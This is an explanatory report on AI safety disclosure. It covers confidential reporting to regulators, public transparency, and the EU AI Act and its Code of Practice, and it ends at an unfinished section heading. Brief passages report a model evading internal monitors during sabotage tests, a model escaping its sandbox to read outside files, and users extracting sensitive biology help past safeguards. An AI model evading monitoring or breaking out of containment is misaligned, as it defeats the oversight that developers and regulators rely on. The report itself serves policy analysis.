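# Who should be told about AI risks: government-only reporting, public disclosure and the EU AI Act

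## AI safety information and the people who might receive it

The companies that build the most capable AI models know more than anyone else about what those models can do and how they fail. They run the tests, design the safeguards and use new models internally, often before customers get access. People outside learn what a company chooses to tell them or what the law requires it to disclose. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written such laws, and each time they had to decide whether the information would go to a government office that keeps it confidential or to the public.

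Safety information is what a developer knows about its model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security and failures, and about its own plans. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task.

### What developers know

Before releasing a model, frontier developers test whether it could help someone do serious damage, for instance by making a weapon or breaking into protected computers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

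Developers also know how well their safeguards work. These include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters that screen questions and answers, and systems that monitor the model's actions. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI published that result, but the exact methods that worked would be far more useful to an attacker.

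Outsiders often know very little about how developers secure a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI says that it encrypts checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) identify several basic security practices, including detecting insider threats, and say that outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers follow them.

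A serious incident is an event involving a model that causes a kind of harm listed in the law, and the developer must report it. In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an event closer to a near miss. During outside testing, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was running, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the event low in severity. Events like this easily go unrecorded. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers harms that happened but not near misses.

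Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Anthropic's staff, for example, used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, after a 24-hour period of stress tests. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain that internal deployment matters to outsiders because a faulty or compromised model that helps with AI research could corrupt the training data of its successors. They want developers to disclose, among other things, the share of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews.

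The last kind of information is a company's plans, including upcoming training runs, release dates and the safeguards it expects to have ready. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI published an update on its preparations and the remaining risks. Companies have commercial reasons to disclose less than this, since rivals would like to know about a new training run months ahead.

### Who could use it

A regulator has legal powers that nobody else on the list has. Depending on the law, it can demand more tests, order a company to fix a fault, impose a fine or keep a model off the market. It can also compare several companies' confidential reports, which no single company can do. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a report about new biological capabilities, which national security experts in government could respond to by proposing further tests. They also list what a government body needs in order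 to use such reports, including staff who understand them and systems secure enough to hold them.

Companies that build products on a model need to know its limits. Suppose a firm makes health software with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When a question triggers the model's biology safeguards, the system sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The firm needs to know about the switching to judge how reliable its product is, but it doesn't need to know how someone might defeat the safeguards.

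Auditors and outside evaluators can check whether a developer's claims are true. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States also found vulnerabilities in non-public versions of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI let them examine, and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards. Evaluators usually cannot order anyone to do anything, so their findings make a difference only if the developer, a regulator or the public acts on them.

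The public includes journalists, academics, campaigners, investors and voters. They can question a company's reasoning, notice when this year's account contradicts last year's, and press lawmakers to act. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and researchers are often the first to spot a technology's harms and that government resources are limited. They conclude that policy should often put public transparency first. But a company's rivals will also read what it publishes, and so may people who want to misuse the model.

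Rival developers can use some safety information, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another's. Kolt and colleagues would share this information only with developers that contribute their own.

### Confidential, public and tiered arrangements

Government-only reporting is a duty to give safety information to a public authority, which keeps it confidential. Public disclosure is a duty to publish safety information. Under tiered disclosure, a developer publishes some information and gives more detailed or sensitive information only to authorities or auditors. The EU's rules are mostly government-only, while California and New York use tiered disclosure.

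Charnock and colleagues propose two reports on internal deployment, a general one for the public and a fuller, confidential one for regulators and trusted evaluators. A company can also serve both groups with one text by redacting it, which means removing sensitive passages before sharing or publishing it. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers sensitive subjects such as weight security and unreleased models. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme with no public report. Governments, participating developers and selected experts would receive information about risks, and only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models.

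A duty to publish requires a company to release information without anyone asking, and all readers get the same text. A citizen's right to request a document usually applies to papers that a public authority already holds, so a request to the authority will not produce a test result it never received. The person asking also has to know or guess that the paper exists, and the authority can refuse on grounds such as trade secrets.

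A legal duty also differs from a voluntary promise, because a company can rewrite its own promises but can be penalised for breaking a legal duty. Many developers make their promises in a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on how firmly they commit to sharing information with governments and with each other. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90%. OpenAI got 10%, because it did not specify what it would share, and seven of the twelve got 25% or less. These scores measure the wording of the promises. OpenAI publishes a good deal that its framework did not commit it to share, but it could stop. Anthropic puts its own commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out in a separate compliance framework how it meets its obligations under Californian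 and EU rules.

### One finding and its possible readers

Biology illustrates why it is hard to choose who should receive AI safety information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems relevant to biosecurity to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading AI models of 2025, while the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. The tasks were all done on a computer, so the results do not show that the same people could carry out the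 steps in a laboratory.

A developer might run a similar trial on an unreleased model and find that it gives novices useful help with a dangerous task. Different parts of that finding should go to different readers.

| Part of the finding | Who needs it, and for what | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps novices, and by how much | Everyone: nobody can judge the decision to release the model without it | Small, though it may attract people who want such help |
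| Who took part, what the comparison group had, whether safeguards were on | Regulators, evaluators and independent researchers, to judge whether the result is sound | Little, if the description of the task stays general |
| The test questions and the model's answers | Evaluators and government biosecurity specialists, to check that the task resembles a real danger | High: the answers may contain usable instructions |
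| The safeguards that the developer added | Everyone in outline; companies building on the model need to know what it will refuse | Low in outline, higher with technical detail |
| Prompts that still defeat the safeguards | Evaluators, to retest them; other developers, to check their own models; regulators, to see that a repair follows | High until the developer fixes the weakness |
| The training data and methods behind the ability | Government specialists | Loss of trade secrets, and possible help to anyone copying the ability |

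The first two rows are the easiest. Zhang and colleagues published their headline figure and method for anyone to read. Anthropic did much the same for Mythos 5.1. In the public system card, Anthropic says it treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It also reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 it considers notable, and lists the types of safeguard in place.

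The questions and answers are harder to handle, because a reader who never sees one cannot judge whether the test was good. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), suggests publishing a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Its example question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen. The redaction hides the pathogen's name, the trait to enhance and about 600 words of laboratory steps. The remaining text still shows how much technical detail the test demands, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. If details are too sensitive even for redacted publication, the developer would show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. Readers would then rely on the institute's judgement as well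 as the company's, which is an improvement only if the institute is competent and independent.

### From promises to law

The first arrangements were voluntary. In July 2023, after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations and support outside efforts to find vulnerabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) traces this history. Later that year, an executive order from President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of safety tests on the largest models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations. His successor rescinded it in January 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which, according to Bommasani and colleagues, promise transparency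 to the public and more detail to trusted actors, including the developers' home governments. Lasting legal duties followed. The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act in 2025.

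## What the EU AI Act makes companies tell regulators

The EU AI Act requires developers to send regulators some safety information unprompted and keep the rest on file in case a regulator asks for it. The regulator is usually the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Act states these duties briefly, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they meet them.

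### Which models the duties cover

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models and Article 55 only to the most capable ones. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

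The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose AI models as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes they do if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model to this category itself, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement printed with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of part of the Code from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They warn that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

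The developer has to tell the Commission that it has such a model within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers can know this early because training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the model stays in the category if the Commission rejects the arguments.

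For models released before 2 August 2025, when these duties began to apply, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Act itself requires

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models with public weights don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for companies building on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

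The Code supplies a standard form for the documentation, which covers details such as the model's design, training data and energy use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for items that it or a national authority strictly needs at the time, so officials cannot search a developer's files for problems. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build on the model can get information more easily. If the makers of a health app need to know more about a model's limits, a developer that signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days, though it can protect its trade secrets.

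Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep records of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay"
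- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Of the duties in Article 55, only incident reporting requires a developer to send anything to the authorities. The article also requires a developer to test its model, but the developer can keep the results until the Commission asks for them. The Act itself therefore requires a developer to report two facts about a model's risks without being asked: that the model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, and that a serious incident has happened. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to what the authorities obtain under Articles 53 and 55.

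### The safety framework

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise to send the AI Office much more, by fixed deadlines. They start with a safety framework, in which each company defines tiers of model capability for each of the main risks, such as biological weapons or loss of human control, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The company also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far.

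The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The same deadline applies to every update.

At least once a year after release, the company must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. The assessment must list any breaches and the reasons for them. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but not this assessment, so officials may have to ask about breaches.

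### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company explains why it thinks the risks of a particular model are acceptable. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set out the report's contents, which cover most kinds of safety information that developers hold.

Measure 7.1 requires a general description of the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies. The company must include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything, and list the topics the model should refuse to help with. It must also say how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models, which gives the AI Office some information about internal deployment.

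Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. A company might write, for example, that its justification assumes criminals cannot easily remove the model's refusals. If someone later finds an easy way to do that, the AI Office can cite the company's statement as evidence that the justification no longer holds. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

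Measure 7.3 covers most of the evidence. The company reports all test results that help to explain the systemic risks, how it ran and scored the tests, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It compares the scores with those of humans where it can. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks. The AI Office should get these samples without the redactions that McCaslin and colleagues suggested for published samples.

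Random choice stops a company from picking only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of its answers, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including such an answer (1 − 0.98^5). The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to add any record of the model's behaviour that materially helps to explain a risk. This still depends on the company recognising such records and being willing to hand them over.

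Under Measure 7.3, the company also describes each safeguard and its limitations to the AI Office, and says which attackers its security should be able to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The AI Office can then check this written account.

The same measure requires a general six-month outlook covering how the company plans to develop the model further, how later and more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. The Code notes that these plans may change.

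Measure 7.4 requires companies to provide any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the company must explain why the Code's exceptions apply. Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a much more efficient way to train models or a change that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

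### When the report arrives

The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model. It may remove passages only where national security law requires this, so it can't remove trade secrets. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must send an interim report without delay, with its justification for going ahead and any wider discoveries covered by Measure 7.5. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, the samples or the description of security, so people may be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees its test results.

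A company can submit its report on the day it releases the model and still be on time. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for a reply, so the AI Office has no chance to approve the model before release. Because the deadline depends on release, a company can also use a model internally for months before it has to submit a report. During that time, the AI Office should know from the Article 52 notice that the model exists, and it may have a rough description from the six-month outlook in an earlier model's report.

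After release, the company must update the report if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a new ability, a new use or a serious incident. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's approval.

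Under Measure 10.1, the company also keeps a file ready for the AI Office, with more detailed descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards, and of how it fits into larger AI systems. The company keeps these for at least ten years after release. It must also track its main risk decisions, but it can wait for a request before gathering those records in one place. Under Measure 10.2, it publishes summaries of the framework and the Model Report, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

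### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The Code sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
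| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

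A complete report contains nine items:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows the model's part in it
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed
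9. any patterns seen in monitoring that may be connected, such as data on near misses.

The initial report needs only the first seven of the nine items. The company can leave out information it doesn't yet have, as long as it says so. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an interim report at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and dealt with the related risks.

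What counts as a serious incident is less clear. The Act's definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, covers an incident or malfunction of "an AI system", meaning a product that uses a model, rather than a model on its own. The resulting harms it lists do not include cybersecurity breaches. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them, the Code expects a report within five days. However, the Code also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording, so a company could argue that no serious incident has happened yet. *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

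### Near misses

The Code has no separate duty to report near misses. A company must consider them when it identifies a model's risks, and should reassess its framework if a near miss suggests the risks are unacceptable. If a near miss materially undermines the justification in the Model Report, the company must update the report, and the AI Office then learns of the near miss. Near misses can also appear in the ninth item of an incident report, but that report is filed only after a serious incident.

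Whether regulators hear about an event like Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 sandbox escape depends heavily on the developer's own judgement. The company would have to include an escape that happened before release in its Model Report if it helped to explain a systemic risk. If the escape happened after release and wasn't a serious cybersecurity breach, the AI Office would hear about it only if the company thought it weakened the case for the model or linked it to a later incident.

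### Incidents in high-risk systems

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* sets up separate reporting for high-risk AI systems, which include products used in hiring, education and biometric identification. The company behind the product usually reports an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The company generally has 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone died and 2 if there was a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority must tell the Commission immediately. For some products, the company reports directly to the AI Office.

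The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed rules for high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 73 was not postponed and applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But it can have little practical effect until the rules on which systems are high-risk apply, and lawmakers postponed those.

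The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* points out that the draft does not cover the similar duty in Article 55. It advises companies subject to both duties to align their procedures where they can.

### One model's calendar

Alder, an invented company, has signed the Code and is about to train a model called Heron. The table covers Heron from the first notice to a cyber incident.

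| Date | What happens | What Alder must send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Alder commits enough computing power to take Heron past 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission by 15 February |
| 15 February | Alder sends the notice | Nothing yet, but it must approve its safety framework by 15 March |
| 15 March | Alder approves the framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office by 22 March |
| 1 June | Alder releases Heron in the EU | Model Report the same day, or an interim report then and the full one by 22 June |
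| 30 August | Criminals use Heron to break into a payroll company's network | Nothing, because Alder doesn't know |
| 9 September | Alder learns that Heron was involved | Initial incident report by 14 September |
| 14 September | Alder sends the initial report while the break-in is still unresolved | Interim reports by 12 October and 9 November |
| 1 October | Alder approves an updated Model Report that takes account of the break-in | Copy to the AI Office by 8 October |
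| 15 November | Alder resolves the incident | Final incident report by 14 January 2028 |

The AI Office is told about Heron 15 weeks before release, but may not see any test results until launch day or three weeks later. It learns of the break-in 15 days after it happens, even though Alder has met every deadline. If Alder hadn't discovered Heron's part in the break-in until December, a report in December would also have been on time. How soon the Office learns of an incident therefore depends on how well developers monitor the use of their models.

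If Heron had helped to cause serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, Alder would have had two days to report the incident after learning that Heron was involved. Without the October update, Alder would have had to submit a routine six-monthly update by 1 December if Heron was still among its most capable models and had changed since June.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, let it demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets it request the documentation that a developer keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The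 scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request on its behalf. Before any formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

If the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* also allows it to test models to investigate systemic risks, and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API, the connection that software uses to communicate with a model, or by other technical means, including the source code. A Model Report is the company's own account, but with access to the model, officials can repeat a test and see whether they get the same result.

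*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request new safeguards, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If the developer offers suitable safeguards during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

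A developer that refuses can face a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage produces the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and at €10 billion the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine for:

- breaking the Act's rules
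- failing to answer an Article 91 request properly
- refusing access for an evaluation
- ignoring a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93.

A company can be fined only if its infringement was intentional or negligent, and it has a right to be heard first. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, and neither is Meta. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer,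 as saying that Europe "is heading down the wrong path on AI".

Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act. If Meta released a model with systemic risk in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission, keep the documentation, test the model and report serious incidents without undue delay. But it would not have promised to send a Model Report at release or to report a cyberattack within five days. Article 55 instead requires non-signatories to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

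It is uncertain how much this differs in practice. Latham & Watkins expect that the AI Office may want non-signatories to meet standards comparable to the Code's, but point out that holding them to the Code would undermine its voluntary nature. A non-signatory must show how its own measures satisfy the Act. Signing offers more legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though signatories can still be fined.

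## What EU law lets the public see

Most of what developers send to the AI Office stays there, but the EU's arrangement is not quite government-only. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and sets up a public database of high-risk systems. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports under certain conditions. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for documents it holds, though the Commission can refuse.

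### The training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the content used to train a model. This duty also covers free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must fill in. A company must post the summary on its website by the time it releases the model in the EU, and update it if it trains the model further on new data.

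The form asks for the total amount of training data only in very broad ranges. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. It then asks about sources, in more detail where the data are already public:

- The company must name each large public dataset. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, that the company used in training.
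- For material it collected from the web, the company lists the domain names that supplied the most content, down to the top 10%. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.
- For data licensed from copyright holders, the company states only that it has such licences and which types of content they cover.
- It names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known or it wants to reveal it.
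- It states whether it trained the model on its users' data or on the output of other AI models.

The summaries are mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, for example when a publisher suspects that a company trained a model on its books. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use them to study the risks of particular training data, but the form requires little information that would help with this. For instance, removing papers about dangerous pathogens from the training data could affect how much help a model gives a novice. Companies must describe on the form how they removed illegal content, but most papers on pathogens are legal, so a company can keep them or filter them out without telling the public.

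The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and fine it if not, but it will not check whether the company used a particular book or article.

### Public lists and the high-risk database

Article 52 of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. The list shows which models are in the most capable category, but not what dangerous things they can do.

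Article 71 sets up a public database of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company behind each system enters the system's name and purpose, a basic description of how it works, whether it is still on the market, and the instructions for use. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must register too. Anyone can search most of the database, but systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

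Companies have little reason to register anything until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. Even a complete database would list products rather than the models behind them, so it would not show how a developer tested whether a model could help with weapons or hacking.

### When the Code requires a public summary

The public depends on Measure 10.2 of the Code for information about the risks of the models themselves. Under this measure, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines whether a company has to publish anything and, if so, how much.

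The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company decides first. The AI Office could disagree. It can ask for the records of risk decisions that the company keeps under Measure 10.1, and it could argue that a signatory that published nothing had broken its promise. But the Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act, not the Code as such, and Article 55 does not mention publication.

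A company could read the condition narrowly and publish very little, arguing that a public summary is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report and the power to act on it. On a broader reading, publication is often necessary because outside researchers find weaknesses that the company and the regulator missed. The narrow reading is defensible, but the Code gives the broader one some support. Its signatories recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding what models do, and they accept that the aim of reducing systemic risk should guide how the measures are interpreted.

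If a company publishes a summary of a Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove anything whose publication would weaken those safeguards or the model's security, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which the Code does not define. The measure does not require the company to mark removals or explain them to the AI Office. It also sets no deadline for publishing the summary, although the AI Office must normally receive the Model Report by release day. The measure does not cover serious incident reports.

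Companies can skip the summary for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model whose risks the company has fully assessed and found acceptable, once the AI Office has its Model Report. It can also be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In both cases, the company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

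1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from differences too small to matter.
3. No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

Suppose Alder, the invented company that released Heron, later brings out a smaller, cheaper version. If the new model scores below Heron on every relevant test and has the same safeguards, Alder doesn't have to publish a summary of the new model's Model Report. A successor much better at hacking than Heron would not be exempt. The exemption therefore mostly covers models that the public has less to learn about.

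One weakness is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if the AI Office has never received a Model Report on it, so the public might get no summary for either the old model or the new one. The company also makes the comparison itself, although it must leave a margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or to apply the full Code to the newer model.

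The exemption covers the safety framework only if all of the company's models are similarly safe or safer, so a company that keeps releasing more capable models can't rely on it.

### How the wording changed in 2025

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released four months before the final version, companies promised to publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" where necessary to "effectively enable" the assessment and mitigation of those risks. The final text keeps the word "necessary" but drops both quoted phrases. "Effectively enable" suggested that companies would publish so that other people could assess the risks. Without it, a company can more easily argue that only its own assessment and the regulator's matter.

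*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, compares the final text with the third draft and reports that the exemption for similarly safe models was new. It says the third draft required all signatories to publish summaries of their framework and of a report on each model, with redactions where appropriate.

Sources differ on whether the Commission was deleting or limiting the code's provisions on public transparency in the last week of drafting. The Commission presented the changes at an online meeting on 3 July 2025. The next day, several civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter, saying the Commission was deleting the provisions because it saw no legal basis for them in the Act. The letter appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). A summary of it in MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code*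 (2025) describes the provisions as "limited".

Members of the European Parliament from several parties then complained of a "last-minute removal", Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. They also asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament about such significant changes when most developers had reportedly received the full text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Code published on 10 July does contain Measure 10.2. Either the drafters restored part of the provision after the protests, or the critics had mistaken a large cut for a complete removal.

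The dispute over the legal basis may explain the measure's awkward wording. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a code meant to help them comply is easier to justify legally if it asks for publication only as a way of doing either.

The open letter makes a good case that publication can do this, because people who know about a risk can find flaws in a company's assessment and prepare defences. Some of its other legal arguments are weaker. It relies on Article 95 of the Act, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct rather than the Code of Practice, and on Article 169 of the EU's founding treaty, which guides EU consumer policy and places no duty on AI companies. The letter suggests that, at a minimum, companies could give the documents to anyone who asks.

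### What authorities must keep confidential

*Article 78* of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, including safety information. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The same rule covers what companies send to the AI Office under the Code.

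According to Recital 167 of the AI Act, the reason is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties of its own.

Article 78 restricts what authorities do with information they receive, so Alder could still publish its own Model Report on its website. The article also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell the public that a model is dangerous without releasing the report behind the warning. Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in some cases listed in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public.

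Authorities must delete the data they have collected as soon as they no longer need it. This lowers the risk of theft, but a historian or journalist who asks for a document years later may find that it no longer exists.

### Asking the Commission for a document

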